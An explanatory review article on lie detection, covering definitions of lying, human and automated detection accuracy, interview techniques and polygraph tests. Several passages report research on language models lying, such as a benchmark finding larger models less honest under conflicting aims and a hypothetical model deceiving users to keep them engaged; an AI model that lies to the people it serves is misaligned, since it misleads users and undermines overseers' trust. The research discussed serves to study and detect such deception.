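# Lie detection between humans and AI: who can tell when the other is lying

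## What counts as a lie and how detection is measured

Lie detection is the attempt to judge whether a speaker believes what they are saying. People do it every day by listening and watching, and they have also built tools for it, from the polygraph to programs that sort written statements. AI systems can also judge whether a person is lying, either from the words alone or with the help of cameras, sensors and purpose-built software. People now have reason to ask whether an AI system is lying to them, and they can try to find out by reading its replies or by using technical tools that examine how it works inside. If AI became good at spotting human lies while people stayed bad at spotting AI lies, the result would be a detection asymmetry that favours the AI systems and whoever controls them. Whether such a gap exists depends a good deal on what counts as a lie and how detectors are scored.

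### Lies, errors and misleading truths

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) sets out the most widely accepted philosophical definition of lying, under which a liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In a short story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he thinks the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. Under this definition the prisoner lied, although what he said was true. Someone who sincerely but wrongly says that the enemy has a certain weapon has not lied. A lie detector therefore has to compare a statement with what the speaker believes, and it can reach a different verdict from a fact-checker, who compares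 the statement with the facts.

Keeping quiet is not lying either, because it involves no statement. Misleading someone with a true statement, which philosophers call paltering, is also not lying. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and Mary answers that he has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she also went out with him last night. She is trying to deceive John, but she has not lied to him. Deceiving traditionally means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, which a person can do by staying silent, saying something true or wearing a borrowed wedding ring. Deception in this sense has to succeed, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. Psychologists use the term more loosely. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition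 that requires only a deliberate attempt to convince, so much of what the field calls deception detection is lie detection in the philosophers' sense.

Philosophers still argue over whether a liar must intend to deceive. In one much-discussed case, a student denies cheating to a dean, knowing that the dean already knows the truth and punishes only those who confess. The student doesn't mean to fool anyone, yet many philosophers would say the student lied. For detection, it is simplest to leave out intent and define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false but presents as true. This excludes jokes, novels and lines spoken on a stage. It includes lies told to an addressee the speaker takes to be a non-person, such as a goldfish or a robot, which the traditional definition rules out. An applicant who invents an income for an automated loan interviewer is therefore lying under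 the definition used here.

### When a language model says something false

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes one small piece of text at a time. Chatbots are language models trained further to answer as a helpful assistant. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can record if they have access to the model itself. Many models also write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is often informative, but it does not always reflect what produced the answer.

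The same false statement from a model can have several causes. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that falsely tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it as a treatment for anxiety. The model may have no good information and have produced a plausible sentence. It may have absorbed the mixed evidence but still agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief would serve. A false answer is a lie only if the model in some sense believes otherwise. In the first case, the model has made an error of the kind researchers call hallucination, which *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) treats as separate from lying.

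In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) turned that condition into a test. They asked a model about a fact three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions if the answer was either-or, and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. A separate prompt put the model in a situation where honesty conflicted with some other aim. They scored a lie if the model's answer to that prompt contradicted its belief, but not if it dodged the question or had no consistent belief. They wrote the scenarios so that a false answer could plausibly mislead somebody, but did not check each answer for intent. Across 27 models of the time, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). Counting every wrong answer as a lie would therefore have made the larger models look more honest.

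Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, take the practical view that a system has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps to predict what it does. The better models meet that standard. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested a range of models in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each area had 500 cases, and the models answered 16 differently framed questions about every case. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of its answers and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked the remaining answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, and were much less accurate for weaker ones.

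That is decent evidence that strong models have something worth calling beliefs, at least in decisions of this kind. But it doesn't establish what a model believes when it gives a particular answer. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, they found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. They concluded that the instruction had probably changed the model's belief, in which case a Gemini that calls itself Qwen is honest but wrong. With people, we can often check what they say they believe against what they do. Someone who refuses to cross a bridge they call safe shows that they doubt it. A model that only chats has no actions besides its words to check, so when two of its statements conflict, it may be unclear which one to treat as its belief.

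Role-play also makes it hard to decide what counts as a lie. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied it and described the agent's rigid posture and unflinching stare. The benchmark counts this as a lie. Smith and colleagues suspect that the model was writing fiction, and the stage directions make that reading plausible. Measurements of models' internal activations suggest that role-play leaves their beliefs mostly unchanged. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models speak as historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that a luminiferous aether carries light. They read the activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones, on a scale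 where false statements average 0 and true ones 1. In the larger model, training on in-character answers moved false claims accepted in the figures' time only 0.05 towards "true". A different kind of training, which makes a model misbehave broadly, moved falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly track how likely a sentence is to appear in text. Still, the contrast suggests that a model can say false things without changing its beliefs, and that some training changes the beliefs too.

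A model playing Darwin probably does say things it "believes" to be false. But the definition of a lie also requires it to speak as if they were true, and a user who asked for Darwin has not been misled. Philosophers dispute whether a language model can vouch for a statement at all. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Such sentences may be true but sound absurd, because to assert something is to vouch for believing it. Most of the models recognised the absurdity, but they seemed to recall a known rule about them rather than work out the absurdity from what a speaker must believe.

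Some researchers avoid these puzzles by dropping belief or intent from the definition. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, counts any material misrepresentation as deception, including a misleading omission, on the grounds that nobody can identify intent from a transcript. Under the functional definition in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), an algorithm deceives if it leads someone to accept a falsehood that the algorithm does not itself act on as true. Shi and colleagues go further, counting any output that systematically produces false beliefs as deception. This is sensible for protecting users, since bad advice about a supplement does the same damage whatever caused it, but it is too broad for lie detection. A sincerely mistaken model has no hidden belief for a detector to find, so only someone who knows the facts can catch its error.

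### Scoring a detector

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right. It can be very misleading when lies are rare. If 95 statements in 100 are true, a program that calls everything true is 95% accurate but catches no lies. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of lies caught and the share of true statements judged true. The same program then scores 50%, which is what random guessing would score on average.

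*Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) pooled experiments in which people caught 47% of lies and correctly believed 61% of truths, for an average of 54%. The other 39% of truths were false alarms, meaning they were judged to be lies. Given equal numbers of lies and truths, judges with those rates would call 57% of all statements true. This tendency to believe statements is called truth bias, and the opposite tendency is lie bias. Either bias can raise accuracy on lies or truths at the expense of the other without any gain in skill, so one should look at both rates.

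Many detectors give each statement a suspicion score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a statement counts as a lie. Raising this threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more lies. The usual measure that does not depend on the threshold is AUROC (or AUC), the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truth. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A detector with a good AUROC may still have no usable threshold, so some studies also report the share of lies it catches when it may flag only 1% of truths.

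Studies of single cues use another measure. A cue is any observable feature that differs on average between lies and truths, such as the number of details in an account, and its effect size (d, or the closely related g) is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. To turn an effect size into an accuracy, picture the scores for lies and for truths as two bell curves of equal width whose centres lie d apart. The best threshold is halfway between them, at a distance of d/2 from each centre. With equal numbers of lies and truths, the share of statements on the correct side is

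accuracy = Φ(d/2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. By this formula, as Loconte and colleagues report, an effect of 0.26 gives an accuracy of 55.2%, and an effect of 0.49, the estimate for the presence of checkable details, gives 59.7%. An effect that psychologists would call medium-sized is thus only about ten points better than a coin. To reach 74.4%, the pooled figure that Loconte and colleagues give for text classifiers, d has to be about 1.3. Under the same assumptions AUROC is Φ(d/√2), or 0.82 for a detector of that strength.

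The formula does not work for every d in this literature. *Accuracy of deception judgments* also reports a d of roughly 0.40 for human judges, which the formula would convert to 58% accuracy, but their actual accuracy is 54%. The figures differ because this d compares average performance with the spread between judges, rather than measuring how far apart lies and truths are.

### When lies are rare

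Laboratory studies usually include about as many lies as truths. In most of life, lies are a small minority of what people say, so the base rate (the share of statements that are lies) matters as much as the detector's quality.

If 50 of 1,000 statements are lies, a detector that is right 74.4% of the time on both lies and truths will catch about 37 lies. It will also wrongly flag 25.6% of the 950 truths, or about 243, so only about 13% of its roughly 280 flags will be right. An unaided person with average human accuracy on lies and on truths would catch about 24 lies and wrongly accuse about 370 truthful speakers, so about 6% of their accusations would be right. Random accusations would be right about 5% of the time.

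With equal numbers of lies and truths, 74.4% of the same detector's flags and about 55% of the same judge's accusations would be right. Both shares are lower at a base rate of 5%, even though the detector and the judge are just as accurate, because truths outnumber lies by 19 to 1. At that base rate, a detector would have to be 95% accurate on both lies and truths for half of its flags to be right. Cutting false alarms helps far more than catching extra lies. If the detector above still caught its 37 lies but flagged only 1% of truths, about 80% of its flags would be correct.

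### Knowing who really lied

These scores mean little unless researchers know independently which statements were lies. This knowledge, called the ground truth, is the field's weakest point. In a laboratory, the experimenter can tell half the participants to lie, or stage a mock theft and question both the thieves and the innocent. The experimenter then knows fairly reliably who lied, but the liars did not choose to lie. Court testimony and online reviews contain lies that people told for their own reasons, but proof is scarce. Researchers may have to infer who lied from a verdict or from the impressions of human readers, even though detectors are built because people are poor at judging who is lying.

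Of the 289 reports on automated detection that Loconte and colleagues reviewed, only 12.46% used statements that the researchers could fully verify. Another 38.06% relied on telling participants to lie or be truthful, with little control over what they then said. People told to fabricate often draw on real memories, and people told to be truthful sometimes include false details. About a quarter of the reports inferred the labels that marked statements as true or false. Compared with studies that had verifiable labels, those that relied on instructions reported accuracy 5.7 points higher, and those that inferred lies from plausible indirect signs, such as court decisions, reported accuracy 5.2 points lower. Some of the difference in accuracy between two published detectors may therefore come from how the statements were labeled.

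The problem is worse with AI, because the ground truth has to include what the model believes. Researchers can instruct a model to lie or train it to say something false, but Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence as a reflex with no belief behind it. Showing that the model is lying requires showing that it believes something else, which is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build test cases only from lies they can expose in some other way, and a detector that does well on those might still miss lies that nobody yet knows how to expose.

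## Experiments in which people judge other people

Psychologists who study how well people detect lies usually assign the lies themselves, so they know which statements are honest. They recruit volunteers, most of them students, and tell each one to lie or tell the truth about, for example, an opinion or something that happened a few minutes ago. Other volunteers then watch recordings of the statements and decide which are lies.

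The average accuracy of 54% given earlier (47% for lies and 61% for truths) comes from *Accuracy of deception judgments*. In it, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. They included only people who judged strangers on the spot, without training or equipment. In a typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 statements of 52 seconds from 16 speakers. Researchers still start from the 54% figure twenty years later.

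Average accuracy is hard to change. The best of 292 groups of judges scored 73% and the worst 31%, but results varied most among the smallest studies. After allowing for sampling error, Bond and DePaulo estimated that the true standard deviation between studies was only 4.5 percentage points. They also describe how researchers repeatedly identify a flaw that might explain the poor scores, correct it, and announce that the new result is the valid one. By 2006, no such correction had made judges accurate enough to be of much practical use.

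People are worst at detecting lies when they can only watch the speaker. Judges averaged 50.5% accuracy from silent video, 53.0% from sound alone and 54.0% from both together. In experiments that compared the formats directly, people who read a transcript did better than people who watched silent video, and about as well as those who had sound and picture. Most of the useful information therefore seems to be in the words, so a person or AI system that can only read isn't at much of a disadvantage. Talking to the speaker doesn't help. People who judged their own conversation partner called 65% of the statements true and were right 52% of the time. Having seen the speaker before raised accuracy from 52.3% to 55.9% in direct comparisons.

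### Talent, experience and training

A few judges in any of these experiments score 75% or more, but luck alone can produce such scores. A judge with a 54% chance of being right about each of 16 statements will get at least 12 right about 7% of the time. Bond and DePaulo's second analysis, in 2008, covered 247 samples of judges. After they removed the variation that chance would produce, the standard deviation in ability was less than one percentage point. Judges differed more in how trusting they were. Some speakers also seemed more honest than others, whether or not they were lying.

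Professional experience makes little difference to how well people detect lies. Bond and DePaulo's earlier analysis includes 20 comparisons in which people such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors assessed the same statements as lay people. The professionals did very slightly worse (d = −0.025), a difference well within the margin of error. Across the wider literature, professionals were more suspicious, calling 52% of statements true, compared with 56% for everyone else. Experience may teach so little because professionals rarely learn of their mistakes; an officer who wrongly disbelieves a witness, for example, may never find out.

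Training people to detect lies has also had limited success. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a $900 million American programme, set up after the September 2001 attacks, that trained airport security staff to watch passengers for 92 cues. Another programme takes three weeks to teach people 52 cues. Lessons about the content of statements appear to help more than lessons about body language, but the gains are modest, and trainees can become more accurate by believing more true statements without catching any more lies.

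### How little there is to see

*Cues to deception* (DePaulo and colleagues, 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of how 158 cues differ between liars and truth-tellers. On average, liars were a little less forthcoming and more tense, and their stories were less compelling. Many of the cues had no discernible link with lying. Among the 88 cues with enough estimates to compare, the median effect size was d = 0.10. Verschuere and colleagues note that with an effect of this size, the scores of liars and truth-tellers overlap by 96%. Someone who made perfect use of one such cue would be right Φ(0.05) = 52% of the time.

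*Lessons From Pinocchio* used simulations to show that publication bias and small, underpowered studies could have greatly inflated many of the effects reported for cues to deception. This is a particular problem for the few cues that look unusually strong, because those are the ones people recommend for practical use.

Combining cues improves accuracy slowly. If n independent cues each separate lies from truths by the same d, adding their scores multiplies the average difference by n and the spread by only √n, so the combined score separates lies from truths by d√n. Four cues with d = 0.10 therefore give a combined d of 0.20 and an accuracy of 54%.

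Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, estimated how far combinations go in practice. They gathered 144 samples of speakers for whom researchers had measured at least two cues and fitted a formula to predict who was lying. The predictions correlated 0.52 with actual lying. A formula always fits the data that produced it too well, so Hartwig and Bond estimated how it would perform on new statements, and the correlation came down to 0.42. The corresponding effect size is

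d = 2r/√(1 − r²) = 0.84/0.91 ≈ 0.93,

which gives an accuracy of about 68%. To get there with independent cues of the median size, one would need 0.10√n = 0.93, or about 86 cues.

The researchers in these studies used about 11 cues on average, so their cues must have been a good deal better than the median cue. In the typical sample, the strongest cue alone correlated 0.43 with lying, but this overstates its strength because Hartwig and Bond could identify it only after seeing the results. Studies with more cues were no more accurate than studies with fewer, so a few good cues evidently account for most of the accuracy. To reach 68%, somebody has to score the behaviour carefully and already have a large set of statements from a similar setting, each known to be a lie or a truth, and a person listening to a stranger for 52 seconds can't do the first and doesn't have the second.

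### Wrong beliefs or weak cues?

A popular explanation for the poor scores is that people look for the wrong things. When researchers asked people in 58 countries how to spot a liar, avoiding eye contact was the most common answer in 51. But liars do not avoid eye contact enough for it to help identify them. This suggests that people would do better if their beliefs were corrected.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested this by examining which cues judges respond to, rather than which cues they say they use. They collected studies that correlated speakers' behaviour with judges' verdicts, and compared these correlations with those between behaviour and actual lying. The table gives some of their results. A positive number means more of the cue goes with more lying, or with more suspicion.

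| Cue | Correlation with being judged a liar | Correlation with lying |
|---|---|---|
| Seeming cooperative | −0.41 | −0.32 |
| Amount of detail | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Sounding uncertain | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Seeming nervous | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Plausibility of the story | −0.47 | −0.11 |
| Looking away | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Seeming competent | −0.59 | −0.02 |

People rely on better cues when they judge whether someone is lying than their stated beliefs about lying suggest. Judges do respond to averted eyes, but they respond more to an implausible story or a lack of detail, which are weak but real signs of lying. Across the 57 cues with enough data to compare, the cues' correlations with judgments of lying matched their correlations with actual lying fairly closely (r = 0.59). The main difference is that judges react to almost every cue more strongly than its actual connection with lying warrants.

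To find out what limits accuracy, Hartwig and Bond used a lens model, a method that the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed for studying judgements based on uncertain signs. It needs two formulas that use the same cues, one to predict who is lying and another to predict whom the judges will suspect. If the errors of the two formulas are unrelated, then

accuracy = R(lying) × R(judgement) × G.

Here accuracy is the correlation between the judges' verdicts and the truth. R(lying) measures how well the cues predict lying, R(judgement) measures how well they predict the verdicts, and G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. A low G would mean that judges rely on the wrong cues. The estimates were

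0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93.

The cues are the weakest factor. If judges relied on exactly the right mix of cues (G = 1), the correlation would rise only from 0.21 to 0.23. If they used their current mix with perfect consistency, it would reach 0.33. If liars gave off cues twice as informative, it would double to 0.42. Studies of human judgement on other subjects support this reading. Their cues predicted the right answer with an average correlation of 0.80, and people's accuracy averaged 0.56.

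The calculation is less certain than it looks because Hartwig and Bond could not measure G directly. They inferred it from the other three numbers, which came from different sets of studies. They acknowledge that G would be between 0.73 and 0.86 if the two formulas' errors are slightly related, as they tend to be in other fields. Wrong cues can also do harm. Seeming incompetent arouses more suspicion than any other cue in the table but is almost unrelated to lying, though the evidence that it is unrelated comes from just 90 speakers. Still, even if G were 0.73, the weakness of the cues would limit judges more than their choice of cues. Judging nervous, inarticulate people less harshly would be fairer to them, but it would not make anyone good at detecting lies.

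### Why people trust by default

If behaviour reveals so little about whether someone is lying, it makes sense to rely instead on how often people lie. Serota, Levine and Boster asked 1,000 American adults in 2010 how many lies they had told in the past day. About 60% said none, and about 5% told nearly half of all the lies. These counts are self-reported and may be too low, but the pattern suggests that most statements from most people are honest.

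Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, built on this with truth-default theory, which holds that people ordinarily accept what others tell them without considering whether it is a lie. They become suspicious only if something prompts it, such as an obvious motive to lie, a story that contradicts itself or known facts, a warning from somebody else, or a manner that seems dishonest. If the prompt is strong enough, they look for evidence. They may then conclude that the speaker lied, stay suspicious, or go back to trusting the speaker.

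If 5% of statements are lies, believing everything is right 95% of the time, while the average laboratory judge would be right about 61% of the time. A statement is then more likely to be a lie than a truth only if the evidence is more than 19 times as likely to come from a liar as from an honest person. The average judge's verdict of "lie" is only about 1.2 times as likely after a lie as after a truth. Even with the 68% formula, only about 3 lies in 1,000 would look suspicious enough to be more probably lies than truths, if its scores follow the usual bell curves.

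These sums give a missed lie and a false alarm equal weight, but one is often worse than the other. A bank may prefer questioning several honest customers to paying one fraudster. A policy of trust also invites abuse, and *Accuracy of deception judgments* points out that liars who can choose their setting should go where people are most trusting. Trusting by default is sensible in everyday life, but much less so during an unsolicited phone call about an inheritance.

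Judges in experiments call only about 56% of statements true, which is weaker support than one might expect for the theory that people presume honesty. But asking judges whether a statement is a lie prompts the suspicion that, according to the theory, is normally missing, so the figure probably understates how trusting people are elsewhere. Bond and DePaulo make a similar argument. They also cite research in which people described how they had discovered a real lie. Few said that the liar's behaviour gave it away at the time. More often the discovery took days, weeks or months, and depended on physical evidence or other people.

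### Are the experiments missing something?

Critics have long argued that laboratory lies are too trivial for researchers to learn much from them. A student who lies about a film for course credit has little to fear, but someone lying to the police may feel terror or guilt. These critics expect some of that feeling to show in the liar's face or voice despite efforts to control it, an idea psychologists call the leakage hypothesis.

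The evidence that lies are easier to detect when the speaker has more at stake is mixed, and the larger comparisons mostly go against it. *Cues to Deception* found that cues were more pronounced when people were motivated to succeed, and in experiments that varied motivation directly, judges were slightly more accurate about motivated speakers. But Bond and DePaulo found no difference overall between studies with motivated speakers (53.9% accuracy) and studies without them (53.4%). Motivated speakers looked less honest whether or not they were lying. In Hartwig and Bond's analysis of combined cues, the correlation with lying was 0.55 for highly motivated speakers, most of whom were covering up real crimes, and 0.54 for people with no special motivation. Strong emotion made no significant difference either. A likely reason is that innocent suspects also have a lot to lose and get frightened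 too.

Only 16 of the 144 samples involved high motivation, so there is room for doubt. The most favourable result for the critics comes from a 2004 study in which Mann, Vrij and Bull showed 99 British police officers clips from interviews with real suspects. The officers were right about 65% of the time, well above the usual average. But no lay people judged the same clips, so the result could reflect the officers' skill or just that these suspects were easy to read.

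Some researchers have suggested that people detect lies unconsciously and then lose the information when they stop to think. In 2014 ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney had participants watch videos of suspects in a staged theft. The participants did no better than chance when asked directly who was lying. They then did a sorting task that measured how quickly they associated each suspect's face with words about honesty or deceit, and they connected liars with deceit faster. The following year, Franz and von Luxburg reanalysed the data and showed that using the reaction times to classify individual suspects was not much better than chance. Both results can be true, because an average difference over many trials may be statistically convincing but far too small to show whether a given person lied.

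In the lens-model results, judges respond to useful cues that they seldom mention in surveys, which suggests that their verdicts already draw on intuitions they can't describe. The 54% accuracy rate therefore partly reflects those intuitions. A hidden ability to detect lies would have to depend on something in the speaker's behaviour that is reflected in neither the judges' verdicts nor the researchers' formulas.

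The strongest objection to the standard experiment is that judges lack what they need to detect lies, because they can't ask questions, check facts or find out what the speaker stands to gain. Levine argues that focusing on cues has distracted researchers from what people say, the evidence bearing on it, and ways of persuading people to be honest. Several methods use questions, content and evidence, and their supporters often claim accuracy of around 70% or better.

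### Asking better questions

An interviewer who already has some evidence can use it to make liars and truth-tellers behave differently. The main principle of this technique, called the strategic use of evidence, is to withhold the evidence until the suspect has committed to a story. If a laptop has vanished from an office, for example, the evidence might be an electronic lock record showing that a colleague's card opened the door at ten past six.

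Before the interview, the interviewer considers innocent reasons why the colleague's card might have opened the door. The colleague might have gone in to borrow a stapler, or lent the card to someone. The interviewer then asks for a full account of the evening without mentioning the lock, followed by more specific questions, such as which rooms the colleague entered after five and whether they had their card with them all day. These questions keep the colleague from adopting one of the innocent explanations later. The interviewer then reveals the record and asks for an explanation. An innocent colleague has little reason to hide the trip and will probably have mentioned it. A guilty one is likely to have left it out or denied it, and now has to contradict either the record or their own story.

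In 2006 Hartwig, Granhag, Strömwall and Kronkvist tested the technique with 82 Swedish police trainees, who each interviewed one suspect in a staged theft. The trainees who had learned it judged 85% of the suspects correctly, compared with 56% for the others. Luke and colleagues ran a similar test with 59 American officers in 2016 and found 65% accuracy for trained interviewers and 43% for untrained ones. The gap was similar, but the second study suggests that trained officers might be less accurate than the first study's 85%. Both studies were small, and the technique works only if the interviewer has evidence that the suspect doesn't know about. The interviewer relies little on reading people and instead catches a contradiction between a statement and a fact, much as anyone might outside the laboratory.

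When there is no evidence, interviewers can try to make lying harder. A liar may have to invent a story, keep it consistent and watch the listener's reaction while suppressing the truth. Interviewers add to this load by, for example, asking the person to tell the story in reverse order or hold eye contact while speaking. They may also ask questions that a liar is unlikely to have prepared for, such as where everyone sat in the restaurant, and encourage the person to say more. A liar has to improvise these details, so their answers should be thinner or less consistent than those of someone who can draw on memory.

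Researchers disagree about how well this works. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Vrij, Fisher and Blank reported 71% accuracy for such methods and 56% for standard interviews. Verschuere and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis that found 60% accuracy, or 55% after a correction for publication bias. The corrected figure is barely above what untrained people manage with a short video. Such corrections are rough, so 55% may be too low, but it would be rash to rely on 71%.

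### Analysing the words

Other methods analyze the transcript without changing how the interview is conducted. One of them, Reality Monitoring, comes from research on how people tell their own memories from things they have imagined. Memories of real events tend to contain more sights, sounds and feelings, and more information about where and when things happened, while imagined events tend to contain more reasoning, as in "I must have been tired, because I went straight home". To apply this to lies, a trained coder rates or counts each kind of content in the transcript, then adds up the scores for sensory, spatial, temporal and emotional information and subtracts the score for reasoning. A high total suggests a real experience.

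German psychologists developed Criteria-Based Content Analysis to assess children's testimony in sexual abuse cases, where there is often no other evidence. An expert studies the case file, interviews the child with open questions that don't suggest answers, and checks the transcript against 19 criteria. Some apply to the story as a whole, such as whether it is coherent and detailed. Others are features that a liar would be unlikely to think of, such as unexpected complications, or would avoid for fear of looking unreliable, such as admitting to a gap in memory. Finally, the expert considers other explanations for the result. Older or more articulate children meet more criteria whether or not their account is true, and coaching can produce a convincing account of something that never happened.

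Oberlader and colleagues combined 55 studies of the two methods in 2016 and found an average effect of g = 1.03, with no significant difference between the methods. By the usual formula, that is an accuracy of Φ(0.515), or about 70%. This is probably the best evidence that careful human analysis can reach this level, although results varied greatly between studies. Neither method has an agreed score above which a statement counts as true, so a researcher who picks the best threshold after seeing the data will get a better result than an expert who must choose one beforehand. Both methods also depend on the speaker having something to describe, so they offer little help with a flat "no, I didn't".

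A narrower test counts only checkable details. It is based on the idea that liars want to sound detailed but are wary of giving details that someone could disprove. The interviewer asks the person to include anything an investigator could verify, and a coder counts the activities that a camera or payment record would have captured, or that a named witness saw. In one set of student alibis that Verschuere and colleagues used, true statements had an average of 8.3 such details and false ones 3.5, an effect of d = 0.69, which would give an accuracy of 63%. The pooled estimate from Loconte and colleagues is lower, at just under 60%. The method should do better when someone actually checks the details, but that requires an investigation.

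Verschuere and colleagues simplified the task further by telling people to ignore everything except how detailed a statement was. They ran nine studies with handwritten alibis, transcripts, videos and live interviews. In the early studies, some participants judged truthfulness in any way they liked, while others only rated detail or checkability and did not know the research was about lying. The unguided ratings barely differed between lies and truths. The ratings of detail and checkability were clearly higher for truths, and two preregistered replications confirmed this. When the researchers chose a threshold in one replication and applied it to the other, ratings of detail classified 65 to 67% of statements correctly and ratings of checkability 69 to 70%, compared with 50 to 52% for unguided judgements.

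Those percentages come from averaging several people's ratings of each statement, which cancels out some individual error. The last two studies are a better guide to what one person can do. Participants who relied on detail alone were right 59% of the time in one study and 66% in the other. Accuracy fell to 54% and 59% among those who also considered three other cues, including unexpected complications and admitted gaps in memory. This suggests that an ordinary person has little to gain from a long list of signs to look for, though it doesn't refute the longer checklists, which trained coders use with much more care.

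The highest figure, 79%, came from a study in which four interviewers questioned 44 people and believed anyone who scored at least 6 out of 10 for detail. They cleared 91% of the truth-tellers and caught 67% of the liars. With only 44 interviews, the true accuracy could easily be 12 points higher or lower. In all nine studies, the liars had been told to lie, and the truth-tellers were willing and able to describe a recent event at length. The rule might do badly with an honest person who remembers little or prefers not to talk. It may also work less well once liars know about it, because they can add details. Verschuere and colleagues expect that people with more at stake would be more likely to do this.

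## Polygraphs and other instruments that record the body

People can rehearse a story more easily than they can control their pulse, so investigators have long hoped to catch liars by measuring their bodies. The best-known instrument, the polygraph, records involuntary reactions while an examiner asks questions. It usually tracks breathing, blood pressure and how well the skin conducts electricity, which increases with sweating. Michigan Public (2025) credits John Larson, a police officer in Berkeley, California, with inventing the modern version a little over a century ago. The public came to know it as a lie detector, a name examiners now tend to reject. A polygraph shows only that a person reacted, so to infer a lie, the examiner needs questions that affect liars and truth-tellers differently.

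### The comparison question test

Most examiners use the comparison question test. *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* (Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka, 2019) illustrates it with a shop robbery. The examiner asks relevant questions such as "Did you rob the Mart last night?", comparison questions such as "Did you ever take something that did not belong to you?", and some neutral questions. Nearly everyone has taken something, so the examiner expects even an innocent suspect to lie on the comparison question, or at least to feel unsure. In a less common version, the examiner tells the suspect to lie on the comparison questions.

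The test usually includes three relevant questions and three comparison questions. The examiner or a computer program scores how strongly the suspect reacted to each one. Stronger reactions to the relevant questions count as a sign of deception, and stronger reactions to the comparison questions as a sign of honesty. If the difference is small, the result is inconclusive.

This procedure assumes that innocent people find a vague question about their past more troubling than an accusation of robbery. But an innocent suspect knows which answer could send them to prison, and the fear of being disbelieved can raise the pulse as much as the fear of being caught. A robber with worse thefts to hide may react strongly to the comparison question and pass. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the main official review of the evidence, called the theory behind the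 test quite weak and found no serious attempt to establish that the reactions measure what examiners think they measure.

### The concealed information test

The concealed information test checks whether a suspect recognizes details of a crime, rather than whether the suspect is lying. Suppose the police know that a thief took a ring and have kept this detail secret. The examiner asks what the suspect knows about the theft, and drops the question if the suspect admits to knowing what the thief took. The examiner then attaches the sensors and shows the suspect the possible answers: a necklace, an earring, a watch, a brooch and a ring. The examiner replaces any item that has personal significance for the suspect, such as the watch if the suspect has just bought one.

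Once the list is settled, the examiner names the items one at a time, 20 to 30 seconds apart, usually going through the list three to five times in different orders. People who recognise the ring tend to sweat more, breathe less deeply and have a slower heart rate when they hear it named. Examiners in Japan typically ask four to seven such questions, each about a different detail of the crime.

An innocent suspect may be terrified throughout, but has no reason to react more to the ring than to the brooch. The other items are therefore a proper control, which the comparison questions are not. They also let the examiner estimate the risk of a false alarm. If all five items seem equally plausible, an innocent person has a 1 in 5 chance of reacting most strongly to the right one. The chance of doing this on at least four of six questions is

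15(0.2)⁴(0.8)² + 6(0.2)⁵(0.8) + (0.2)⁶ ≈ 0.017,

or less than 2%.

Laboratory results fit this reasoning well. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* describes the psychologist David Lykken's first mock-crime experiment, in which the test caught 88% of the guilty participants and cleared all the innocent ones. A later meta-analysis cited by Matsuda and colleagues found that laboratory tests missed 19.4% of guilty people and wrongly identified 4.1% of innocent people as guilty, for a balanced accuracy of about 88%. Matsuda and colleagues also describe a study in which 36 Japanese examiners judged recordings from 152 people, 80 of whom had committed a mock crime. Excluding the 20.4% of cases they found inconclusive, the examiners identified 86.4% of the guilty and cleared 94.5% of the innocent. If inconclusive cases were equally common among the guilty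 and the innocent, the examiners identified about 69% of all the guilty participants.

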